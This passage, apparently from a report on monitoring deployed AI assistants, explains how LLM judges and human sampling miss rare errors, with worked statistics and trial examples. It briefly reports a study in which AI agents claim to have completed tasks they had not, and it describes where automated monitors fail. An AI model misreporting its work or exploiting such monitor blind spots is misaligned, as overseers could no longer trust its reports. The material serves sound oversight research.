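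Adobe's scale measures whether users can spot an error and recover from it, but not how much harm it does. A wrong return deadline and a wrong description of a menu can both be severity 0. Fox and colleagues graded consequences, and called an error critical if it could plausibly change a patient's treatment or safety. The support company in the running example would need both kinds of grade, the first to help predict which errors customers will report and the second to help predict which errors will cost customers money.

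Written definitions seem to make such grades more consistent. In the companion study to the census, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two AI models graded the importance of the same medical details without a written guide, and their agreement was only 0.18. Two models with a guide reached 0.66, but the models and many of the details were different, so the guide may not be the only reason for the higher agreement.

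### What LLM judges miss

The companion study tested whether LLM judges can find errors. Fox and colleagues started with notes they had corrected against the transcript and made copies that each contained one error. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered something in 202. The judge saw the transcript and scored the original and the copy separately. The main measure was how often the flawed copy scored lower, with ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

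Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The researchers also tested the judge Composo uses in its business, which scored 0.89 and 0.52, respectively.

In ordinary use, a judge sees a single note, with no clean copy to compare it with, and must decide whether to flag it. Among the designs that kept false alarms (flags on sound notes) to 10% or less, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of notes without one. Because those rates are so close, a hospital can learn almost nothing from a flag about whether something is missing.

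A judge can check each sentence in the note against the transcript, but to find omissions, it first has to work out what the note should contain.

Listing the source's facts first turns that open question into a series of lookups. Suppose a patient reports three days of pain, no fever and an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. The model lists those three facts before it sees the note, then searches the note for each one. If it can't find the allergy, it can report that the allergy is missing.

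Fox and colleagues built a version that also removes doubtful facts from the list, grades the rest by severity, and flags a note if any critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure, run on a model with time to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. For critical omissions alone, Fox and colleagues' version caught 39.7% and the single prompt caught 58.9%.

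How a system combines the lookups also affects how many omissions it catches. An average note had about 38 facts to check, so one missing fact barely changed the share of facts present, which was 95.3% in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. In a test on 178 notes, a cut-off based on that share caught 7.6% of the omissions. Flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same lookups and with the same number of false alarms.

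Even the better methods missed most omissions, and they almost always failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. The cut-offs that worked on the test notes failed on the commercial scribes' notes, so a hospital would have to reset them using its own notes. The eight basic judges ran without reasoning, so their scores probably understate what a current system can do. With reasoning, one judge's score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, and a judge built on a Google model caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. Both were still much better at finding added or altered content.

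A judge may also detect an error but have no suitable category for it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined their company's own assistant, which takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its judge scored test conversations on whether the assistant understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the service. In 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected fault 125 times. Of these notes, 114 concerned the customer's basket or the confirmation of the order. The form had no category for either, and 113 of the 114 were recorded under brand voice.

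None of the 125 notes stopped a conversation from passing. The company's automated check passed a conversation unless the software hung or failed a fixed test, and it ignored the judge's scores. All 100 conversations in one batch passed, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them.

### When false alarms outnumber errors

Suppose the company in the running example has a much better judge than these. It checks all 50,000 conversations a month, catches 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags only 1% of sound conversations.

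| Conversations | Number | Share that the judge flags | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious error | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Sound | 49,990 | 1% | 500 |
| All | 50,000 | 1.02% | 509 |

About one flag in 57 marks a real error. Staff would need about 25 hours a month to read all the flags at three minutes each. The company also couldn't tell from the number of flags that serious errors had doubled, because flags would rise from 509 to about 518, and chance alone typically moves the monthly total by about 22.

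*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to schools. Over six months, its judges made 2.5 million evaluations and produced 140,000 flags. A second model rechecked the flags and failed to confirm 94% of them. Some of those may have been real faults that the second model missed. But when the team checked the 4,002 flags from a set of 2,482 test cases, only 24 (0.6%) were real.

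MagicSchool made three changes. For most types of error, it ran the judge several times and kept a flag only if every run raised it. It also chose the best model for each type of error and rewrote many of the instructions to count only clear, material failures. On the same test cases, 88 flags remained, and 43 of them (48.9%) were real, so staff had far less to read and found more real errors.

Part of that improvement came from a change in the review standard. For six of the 21 types of error, including excessive praise and poor writing style, a single instance no longer counts unless the fault dominates the response. MagicSchool did not apply this rule to factual errors, where it would wrongly excuse one incorrect deadline in an otherwise helpful answer. To check that the judges still caught severe failures, the team gave them 570 invented examples, and the judges flagged every one. The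 team had made those errors unmistakable, so the result is weak evidence that the judges would catch one as ordinary-looking as "sixty days".

A small model trained to detect a specific kind of error can detect it better than a general-purpose LLM judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined false successes, in which an AI agent reports completing a task that it has not completed. When each method could flag 10% of the agents' attempts, the strongest LLM judge found 13% of the false successes, barely more than the 10% expected from random selection. A small statistical model trained on the problem found 72%, and half of its flags were correct.

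### Estimating the true error rate

If a company knows how often its judge makes mistakes, it can try to correct for them. Rogan and Gladen published the standard method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. When the judge's task is to flag errors, the formula is

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

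The true rate is the share of outputs that contain an error, and the flagged rate is the share that the judge flags. Sensitivity is the share of erroneous outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of error-free outputs that it does not flag. To estimate both, people label a sample of outputs, and the company compares their labels with the judge's.

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, the formula follows from where the flags come from. Some are on outputs with errors and the rest are on sound ones, so

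flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving this equation for the true rate gives the correction. In the running example, the flagged rate is 1.0178%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99%, so the estimate is

(0.010178 + 0.990 − 1) ÷ (0.900 + 0.990 − 1) = 0.0002, or 0.02%.

That answer is right only because the example gives the exact specificity. The next table shows what happens if the company's estimate is off by a tenth of a percentage point.

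| Specificity that the company assumes | Estimated rate of serious errors | Serious errors per month |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.09% | Impossible |
| 99.0% (correct) | 0.02% | 10 |
| 99.1% | 0.13% | 66 |

People would have to label about 38,000 sound conversations to measure a specificity of 99.0% to within a tenth of a percentage point, and the company still could not tell 66 serious errors from none. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the general result that false alarms distort the estimate far more than missed cases do when the thing being counted is rare. Here the uncorrected flagged rate is about 51 times the true rate.

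Real calibration samples are usually far smaller than 38,000. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same point. The judge's estimated specificity of 96.8% came from 94 labelled pairs, which leaves a plausible range of about 91% to 99%. That may be good enough for counting something common. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether AI systems recommended items that weren't in a catalogue. One of its specificity estimates used only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates that depended on it were below zero.

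The correction also fails when a judge barely distinguishes bad outputs from good ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes unstable as the denominator approaches zero. For the basic judge that flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of clean ones, the denominator is 0.083 + 0.935 − 1 = 0.018, which multiplies any mistake in the flagged rate by about 56. Zhang and colleagues note that when a check flags nothing, as happened with the coffee orders, no correction can recover the true rate.

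Sensitivity and specificity must also hold for the outputs the company wants to measure. A judge calibrated on short questions about deliveries may raise more false alarms on long disputes about refunds. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) argues that a larger calibration sample doesn't solve this if it comes from a different mix of cases.

The correction works much better for common errors. Suppose 5% of the company's conversations contain an error of any severity. The same judge would flag 5.45% of all conversations. If the company wrongly assumed a specificity of 99.1%, it would estimate an error rate of 5.1%, which is close to the true rate, although the same wrong assumption made serious errors look more than six times as common as they are.

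### What a judge that reads everything is good for

A judge that can't measure the rate of serious errors can still find many of them. The 509 flags in the running example include nine of the month's ten serious errors, whereas a random sample of 509 conversations each month would include one about every ten months. Staff who read the flags could send those nine customers the correct deadline before they lose their refunds, and could look for what made the assistant give the wrong deadline. A later section covers how to combine such flags with random checks.

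This works only if the judge has access to the company's returns policy. Omissions will still be hard to detect. If ten of 50,000 medical notes lacked a critical fact, the version that lists facts and checks them one by one would catch about four of the ten and raise about 1,350 false alarms.

A judge can also help track common errors over time. If the share of conversations with any error rose from 5% to 10%, the company would see about 4,950 flags a month instead of 2,725. That increase is far more than chance could explain, so the company could tell that something had gone wrong without knowing the exact error rate.

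However, the judge has to stay the same. At MagicSchool, a supplier upgraded the model behind the judge that checked factual accuracy, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team spent considerable time establishing that the drop came from the judge and not the product. Zhang and Esposito treat a new version of a judge as a new reviewer, so a company that changes versions should run the old and new ones on the same outputs until it knows how much their verdicts differ.

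## How many outputs are checked, and what can such a sample show?

Staff at the company in the running example check 2% of the assistant's conversations, an ordinary sampling rate for customer service. Whether that is enough depends on how many conversations they check and how rare the errors are.

### How much organisations check

Contact centres, which handle customers' calls, emails and chats, have checked samples of their employees' work for decades. An often-repeated industry figure is that centres check 1–3% of calls, but it has no clear original source. The closest match is ICMI's *The Impact and Influence of Analytics and Quality Management* (2019), a survey of 258 people, nearly all in the United States. Depending on the channel, between a third and almost half of the centres checked 1–3% of interactions. The survey form listed that range as an answer, so the result may partly reflect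 how the options were grouped. For incoming calls, 12% of centres checked every one.

An older poll also found low rates of checking. Jones (2016), *Less than 2% of Interactions Evaluated for Quality Purposes*, surveyed 113 people at an industry webinar. Of these, 35% said their centre checked 1% of interactions or less, and another 33% said 1% or 2%. The article's summary incorrectly calls the 35% a "majority". Other publishers give ranges without supporting data. Gartner's *Evaluate 100% of Service Interactions With Auto QA* puts manual review at 2% to 5% of all interactions, and McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* puts it below 5%. The telephone company Vonage says there is no definitive standard but suggests 1% to 4%.

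Some of these publishers benefit if manual checking looks inadequate. NICE, which sells software that scores every interaction, sponsored the ICMI survey, and the 2016 webinar promoted automated analysis. But staffing levels make the range believable. According to *Contact Center Quality Assurance* (2022), a survey by COPC, a consultancy that certifies contact centres, an outsourced centre typically has two quality staff for every 100 front-line workers. Suppose each worker handles 1,000 contacts a month and each checker spends 150 hours a month on evaluations. ICMI's respondents typically took 6 to 15 minutes per evaluation form, so the two checkers could evaluate 1,200 to 3,000 of the 100,000 contacts, or 1.2% to 3%. The share would be higher if supervisors also checked calls, and lower if the checkers spent some of those hours coaching.

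Software could make far more checks possible, but many contact centres don't use it yet. Call Centre Helper's *Are You Ready to Embrace the New Dawn for Quality Assurance?* reports that 40% of centres in its 2025 survey used no AI for quality checks. In ContactBabel's *Quality & Call Recording* (2026), based on a survey of 215 UK contact-centre managers and directors, 90% said a lack of time to analyse data was a problem.

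Centres check automated services even less, because they designed their checks to coach employees. In COPC's survey, 58% of organisations checked quality only on channels with human staff. ICMI found that 45% of centres had an automated telephone service but only 7% checked its quality. A company that replaces employees with an AI assistant may therefore stop reviewing the kinds of conversations those employees handled.

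The medical studies described earlier checked larger shares of outputs. Physicians at Davis reviewed 4.7% of their AI-drafted notes, and the panel in the first Nairobi study read the records of 14% of visits. These were research projects, so their figures don't show how much hospitals routinely check. T-Tech, the company that replaced its old support bot, also checks more than most contact centres seem to. Stoianov and colleagues report that its assessors reviewed 13,615 consultations on 19 days after the launch. If traffic stayed at the level of the earlier trial, that was roughly one in seven consultations.

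### The chance of seeing an error

Suppose each conversation has a probability *p* of containing a serious error, and errors occur independently. The probability that one conversation is sound is 1 − *p*, so the probability that all *n* conversations in a random sample are sound is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing at least one error is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

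The company has one serious error in every 5,000 conversations and checks 1,000 a month, so its chance of seeing one is

1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰ = 18%.

In about four months out of five, the sample contains no serious error, even though ten customers received one.

A clean sample still puts a limit on how common errors can be. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a sample would come out clean only 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. The limit is therefore about

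3 ÷ *n*,

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 clean checks it is 0.3%, or 150 serious errors a month. A manager who reports that staff found no serious errors could be running a service with ten a month or one with 150.

By the same arithmetic, a 95% chance of seeing at least one error requires 3 ÷ *p* checks, or about 15,000. The company would need 15 months to do that many at its current pace. At six minutes each, the bottom of ICMI's range, they would take 1,500 hours. The assistant saves 833 hours a month in the earlier example, so doing all the checks in one month would take more time than the assistant saves that month.

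If the sample does contain a serious error, the company still won't know the rate. Each conversation in the sample represents 50, so finding one error gives an estimate of 50 a month, finding two gives 100, and the estimate can never equal the true figure of ten. The 95% confidence interval after finding one error in 1,000 checks is about 1 to 280 errors a month.

### Why the percentage matters so little

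Neither formula contains the total number of conversations. The next table applies the same 2% sampling rate to companies of different sizes, each with one serious error per 5,000 conversations.

| Conversations a month | Checks at 2% | Chance of seeing a serious error | Upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 2% | 3% |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 18% | 0.3% |
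| 500,000 | 10,000 | 86% | 0.03% |

Under a rule such as "check 2% of everything", the largest company learns far more from its sample than the smallest does. Small services get too little evidence, and large ones may get more than they need.

The percentage checked begins to matter when the sample is a large part of the whole, because fewer conversations remain unchecked. If a company checks a share *f* of its conversations, the margin of error is multiplied by √(1 − *f*). Checking 2% makes the margin only 1% narrower, but checking 50% makes it 29% narrower, and checking 100% eliminates it. For the same reason, if the company in the running example drew all its checks from a single month, it would need about 13,000 checks instead of 15,000.

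A sample of 1,000 conversations is large enough to measure common errors. If 5% of conversations contained an error of any severity, the sample would include about 50 of them, and the estimate would usually fall within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. A quality team can therefore have a good estimate of its ordinary error rate while knowing almost nothing about the rarer errors that cost customers money.

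### How many errors a 5% limit permits

A moderate sample can be enough to show that an assistant meets an error limit. In T-Tech's trial, the critical-error rate was 0.7% in 722 randomly drawn segments, which works out at five segments. If the true rate had been at the company's limit of 5%, we would expect about 36 such segments, and the chance of finding five or fewer would be less than one in a billion. The assistant therefore clearly met the limit.

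The sample shows less about the exact rate, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 1.6%. In the trial, the old bot and the new assistant each got 45% of eligible traffic, and together they handled 35,297 conversations in eight days. At that pace, all eligible traffic would come to about 147,000 conversations a month. If each conversation counts as one segment, the interval corresponds to about 440 to 2,350 critical errors a month, compared with about 7,350 at the 5% limit.

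That limit is not unusually lax. COPC publishes average results from the centres it certifies for critical errors that affect customers, the business, or compliance with rules. Depending on the type of error, between 86% and 98% of checked contacts have none. Organisations define "critical" differently, so these figures can't show whether T-Tech's assistant does better or worse than a typical centre, but they show that an error rate of several percent is normal in the industry.

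A 5% limit is also easy to meet. By the rule of three, 60 checks with no critical errors are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 5%. In T-Tech's earlier trial of candidate systems, all three of the systems it had trained in-house met the limit, including one with a critical-error rate of 3.1%. T-Tech chose the system with the lowest rate, though the limit alone did not require this.

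A company could instead start from the number of people it is prepared to see harmed. If the company in the running example would accept at most 20 serious errors a month, its limit is an error rate of 0.04%, and it needs 7,500 checks with no serious errors to show that it meets that limit. If one check finds a serious error, the company needs about 12,000 checks in total, with no further errors. A strict limit therefore requires a lot of checking, which may be one reason limits are loose in practice.

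### Choosing which conversations to check

The formulas assume that every conversation has the same chance of being sampled. In COPC's survey, 63% of executives said their organisation selected contacts at random, while 25% said the assessor chose them. Even samples described as random are often picked by a person. In ICMI's survey, supervisors or evaluators drew random samples by hand at 73% of centres, and 22% of centres used software.

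A supervisor in a hurry may skip long conversations. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 conversations are long, and they contain five of the ten serious errors. If the supervisor picks 1,000 at random from only the other 45,000, the chance of seeing a serious error falls from 18% to 11%. Finding no errors in that sample also puts no limit on the error rate in the long conversations.

Deliberately choosing which conversations to check can help find errors. A supervisor who checked 1,000 of the long conversations would have a 67% chance of seeing a serious error. But if the company treated that sample as typical, it would on average overestimate the overall rate of serious errors fivefold.

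Jacobs (2026) argues in *Too Much, Too Little, Too Late* that software should analyse nearly everything and direct people to the outliers, because a 2% random sample will miss most rare events. In the previous section's example, the company could read all 509 conversations that the LLM judge flagged, which include nine of the ten serious errors, and use its other 491 checks on a random sample of the unflagged conversations.

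The random part is still necessary because it is the only check on what the judge misses, but it would be a weak check. If all 491 conversations were clean, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 0.6% of the unflagged conversations, or about 300 missed errors. The company would have helped nine customers but could not show that only one error remained.

### Checks spread thinly

Contact centres usually spread their checks across employees. Robinson's *Most Contact Centres Monitor Less Than Six Calls Per Agent Every Month* describes a March 2013 poll of 115 people, two-thirds of whom said their centre checked six calls or fewer per worker per month. ICMI found an average target of seven evaluations per period, most often a month. Seven clean checks are compatible with an error rate of up to 35%. (The rule of three gives 43%, but is accurate only for samples of about 30 or more.) Seven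 checks may be enough to start a coaching conversation, but they can't establish that an employee rarely makes mistakes.

Checking the same number of chats for every worker also distorts the overall average. A worker who handles 200 chats a month counts as much as one who handles 2,000, so the average describes the typical worker rather than the typical chat. The company can correct this by weighting each worker's results by the number of chats they handled.

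An AI assistant has an advantage here, because all 1,000 checks concern the same system. But the assistant may be reliable on one subject and poor on another. If the company's conversations were spread evenly over 50 subjects, the sample would include about 20 on returns. If the checks found no errors in those 20, the upper limit on the error rate for returns would still be about 14%. The assistant could therefore give the wrong deadline in one return enquiry out of eight, and the company might not notice.

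### Errors that arrive together

Software errors tend to repeat. If an update causes the assistant to misread the returns policy, it may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a similar question until somebody fixes it.

Timing matters as much as the number of checks. If staff do the month's 1,000 checks in the first week and the supplier updates the model on the 20th, those checks can't catch the new errors. Spreading the checks evenly is better but slow. In the three days after the update, staff would check about 100 of 5,000 conversations, and a clean result would still allow for 150 serious errors. The company would learn more by moving some of the month's checks to the days just after each update. Combining 15 months of clean samples to reach 15,000 checks doesn't solve the problem either, because they would probably cover several versions of the model.

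Reading conversations in batches weakens the evidence further. It is convenient to open one afternoon's log and read 20 in a row, but if they resemble one another, the twentieth adds less than the first. Statisticians divide the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of conversations in a batch and *r* measures how alike they are. It is 0 if conversations in the same batch are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong together. With batches of 20 and an *r* of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so 1,000 checks are worth about 345. The upper limit after a clean sample rises from 150 serious errors a month to about 435.

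When an assistant repeats an error, the damage is easier to repair. Once a reviewer finds one customer who was told "sixty days", staff can search the logs for the same phrase and contact the others.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Everything so far assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the conversations they read. If they catch only a share *d* of those errors, the chance of detecting at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *p* × *d*)ⁿ, and the upper limit becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*). McKinsey, in arguing for automation, estimates that manual scoring in contact centres is 70% to 80% accurate. Accuracy in filling in a form is not the same as the share of serious errors caught, but a value of *d* in that range is a reasonable guess for an attentive team. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients caught about a third of the errors.

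| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Chance that 1,000 checks reveal a serious error | Serious errors a month still possible after a clean result | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 75% | 14% | 200 | 20,000 |
| 33% | 6% | 450 | 45,000 |

With reviewers like those doctors, the company would have to check almost every conversation to be fairly sure of finding one of its ten serious errors.

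Whether using several reviewers helps depends on how the company combines their verdicts. T-Tech trained its assessors and made them pass an exam, and its rule that three of the five must agree prevents one assessor's eccentric judgement from counting against the assistant. But if each assessor, working independently, has a one-in-three chance of noticing a subtle error, at least three of the five will notice it only 21% of the time. The majority rule would then catch fewer such errors than a single assessor. For an obvious error that each assessor notices 75% of the time, the rule raises the detection rate to 90%. T-Tech's 0.7% is probably more reliable for blatant mistakes than for a plausible wrong deadline.

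## How large must a study be to detect a rare but serious error?

The company in the running example needs about 15,000 checks to be fairly sure of seeing one serious error. It needs about 235,000 to show that an update has doubled the rate of such errors, because it has to measure the rate before and after the update precisely enough to tell the two apart.

### Comparing two error rates

If staff check the same number of conversations from before and after the update, they will probably find different numbers of errors even if the update changed nothing. The company therefore needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to blame on chance. Any such rule will sometimes raise a false alarm and sometimes miss a real change. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. A study's statistical power is its probability of detecting a real change of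 a given size. The usual target is 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the change.

With those two conventions, the number of checks needed in each group is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ is the error rate before the update and *p*₂ is the rate after it. The figure 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. According to Noordzij, Tripepi and colleagues (2010), in *Sample size calculations*, raising the power to 90% takes about a third more checks.

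The part in square brackets measures how much the two samples vary by chance. The last part is the difference the company wants to detect. Because it is squared, a study needs many more people to detect a small difference. Noordzij and colleagues give the example of a study that needs 1,000 people per group to detect a difference of 4.8 percentage points and 4,000 to detect one of 2.4.

For a rise from 0.02% to 0.04%, the formula gives

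7.84 × (0.00019996 + 0.00039984) ÷ 0.0002² ≈ 118,000.

| Error rate before and after | Checks needed in each group | Errors expected before and after | Time per group at 1,000 checks a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 | 77 and 116 | 8 months |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 | 2 years |
| 0.02% and 0.04% | 118,000 | 24 and 47 | Nearly 10 years |

The studies in the last two rows each need about 70 errors in total, even though one needs five times as many checks as the other. This is why Noordzij and colleagues recommend planning such studies around the number of events, not the number of people.

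Even if staff read all 50,000 conversations from the month before the update and all 50,000 from the month after, they might not be able to tell whether the update had made serious errors more likely. They would know exactly how many customers had received a serious error in each month, but an increase from ten to twenty could still be due to chance. If the underlying rate had doubled in this way, the comparison would have only about 45% power to detect it.

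The study must be even larger if reviewers miss some errors. If they catch only a third of serious errors, as the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies did, both observed rates fall to a third of the true rates, and the company needs about 353,000 checks in each group.

### The baseline is half the work

To compare the assistant with human staff, the company would need to do half of those checks on conversations that staff handled before the change, using the same review standard.

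Using an earlier period as the baseline can also bias the comparison, however large the sample. If the update arrives in late November, the second group will contain more questions about Christmas deliveries, and errors may rise for that reason alone. The company can avoid this by running both versions at once and assigning customers to them at random, as T-Tech did with its old bot and new assistant. Reviewers should not know which version they are reading.

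### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Suppose the company checks 1,000 conversations before the update and 1,000 after, finds no serious errors in either group, and reports no significant difference. It would almost certainly have reported the same thing if errors had doubled. With samples this small, a statistically significant difference would require something like no errors before the update and six after. At an error rate of 0.04%, the chance of finding six or more in 1,000 conversations is about four in a million.

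*Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025) explains that a non-significant result can mean either that nothing changed or that the study was too small to detect a change. A confidence interval is more informative because it shows how large a change is consistent with the data. In this case, by the rule of three, the error rate after the update could be as high as 0.3%, fifteen times the old rate.

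Developers face the same problem when they test a model before release. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) considers how often models write code with security flaws. Two thousand runs of a model typically produce no failure, whether before or after extra training meant to make the code safer. Developers can then calculate an upper limit for each failure rate but can't tell whether the training helped. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people use language models so much that failures nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

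A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by requiring the company to show that an update doesn't increase errors by more than a tolerable margin. The company sets this margin in advance, and the update passes only if the whole confidence interval for the change in errors lies below it. A study that is too small produces a wide interval, so the update fails instead of passing by default.

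If the company would tolerate any increase smaller than a doubling, and the update changes nothing, the company needs about 78,000 checks in each group for the update to have an 80% chance of passing. If it would tolerate an increase of only 20%, it needs almost two million in each group, which is more than three years of all its conversations.

Comparing each update only with the previous version can also miss a gradual rise in errors. Five successive updates that each raised errors by 15% would double the error rate, although each update's rate would be within 20% of the previous version's. Testing each update against the original version would avoid this problem.

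Tests that allow a tolerated margin differ in where they put the burden of proof. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals choose a tolerable drop in performance and then test whether an AI tool has exceeded it. Their paper covers tools that predict diagnoses or risks, not language models. Under their test, the tool counts as acceptable until the data show otherwise, so a hospital that checks very little will rarely get an alarm. This would still improve on common practice. They cite a review that found a plan for monitoring after launch in only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

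### A trial that measured harm beside workload

A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening shows what it takes to study a rare harm properly. Its software scores X-ray images instead of writing text, but, like an AI assistant, it is meant to reduce the work of scarce staff. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more.

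*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reported interim results after about 80,000 women had joined. Radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group than in the standard double-reading group (46,345 compared with 83,231). Nobody timed the readings, but at 50 an hour the difference would be 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. Screening found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it.

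Neither figure shows how many cancers the radiologists missed. To measure that, the trial used interval cancers as its main outcome. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years if no further screening is due. The researchers had workload data by September 2022, but counting interval cancers required at least two years of follow-up, and the final results appeared in January 2026.

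To protect the women during the trial, Lång and colleagues planned a safety check at 80,000 participants. They could have stopped the trial if screening with AI was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it found 6.1.

They also set a non-inferiority margin in advance, accepting up to 20% more interval cancers because AI would save so much reading. At the rate later seen in the group without AI, that is about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

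*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial met its margin. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

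The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that AI was associated with 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, with a confidence interval from 70 fewer to 28 more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction from 176 to 155 per 100,000, a new trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as this trial had.

The trial barely had enough data even for its more modest aim. The researchers expected 100,000 women to give at least 80% power, which seems optimistic unless they also expected AI to reduce interval cancers. If both groups had matched the higher rate, with about 93 interval cancers each, the confidence interval would have run from roughly 0.75 to 1.33, and AI would have failed the test despite being as safe as the method it was compared with.

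A margin can also be so wide that a measurably worse result passes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 past mammograms with a 5% margin. The software correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the first radiologist. It would therefore have raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 of these women, and this still counted as non-inferior. The software also detected considerably more cancers, which may justify the extra false alarms, but a reader who sees only "non-inferior" wouldn't know about this trade-off.

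Interval cancers are a useful measure of harm because they come to light even when neither the software nor the radiologist flagged the image. The woman eventually becomes ill, and Sweden records her diagnosis in a cancer registry. The support company has no such record of customers who received the wrong return deadline, so it has to find its errors by reading the assistant's replies.

### Checking risky conversations more often

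A company that can't check 118,000 conversations can check a larger share of those where it expects errors. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 monthly conversations are about returns and contain eight of the ten serious errors, while the other 45,000 contain two. The company checks 400 conversations about returns and 600 about other subjects, instead of drawing all 1,000 at random from the full 50,000.

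The sample now contains too many conversations about returns, so the company has to weight the results. Each check on returns represents 5,000 ÷ 400 = 12.5 conversations, and each of the others represents 45,000 ÷ 600 = 75. The estimated number of serious errors a month is therefore

12.5 × (errors found in returns) + 75 × (errors found elsewhere).

The table compares this with two other ways to divide the same 1,000 checks. The last column is the standard deviation of the estimate around the true figure of ten.

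| Checks on returns | Checks on other subjects | Serious errors expected in the sample | Typical error in the monthly estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (in proportion) | 900 | 0.2 | 22 |
| 400 | 600 | 0.7 | 16 |
| 900 | 100 | 1.4 | 31 |

The second row requires half as many checks as the first for the same precision. If an update doubled the errors in both groups of conversations, the company could detect the increase with about 59,000 checks before the update and 59,000 after. At its current pace, each set would still take nearly five years.

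The division of checks in the bottom row finds the most errors to fix but gives the worst estimate of how common errors are. Each of the 100 checks on other subjects represents 450 conversations, so a single error there would add 450 to the estimated monthly total.

The method depends on the company knowing where errors are likely. Suppose an update makes the assistant invent warranty terms in ten conversations a month, none of them about returns. With random checks, staff would find one of these errors about every five months. With 600 checks on other subjects, it would take seven and a half months, and with 100, almost four years. The weighted estimate would still be correct on average, because a rare month with a huge estimate would balance the many months when staff found none of these errors, but a manager would see years of reassuring figures before that month came.

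### Letting a model choose what to check

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, does the same thing with a risk score for each item instead of two groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by its risk score. A small minimum ensures that every item can be selected, and items without a score get a typical one. The estimate then gives less weight to items that were more likely to be selected.

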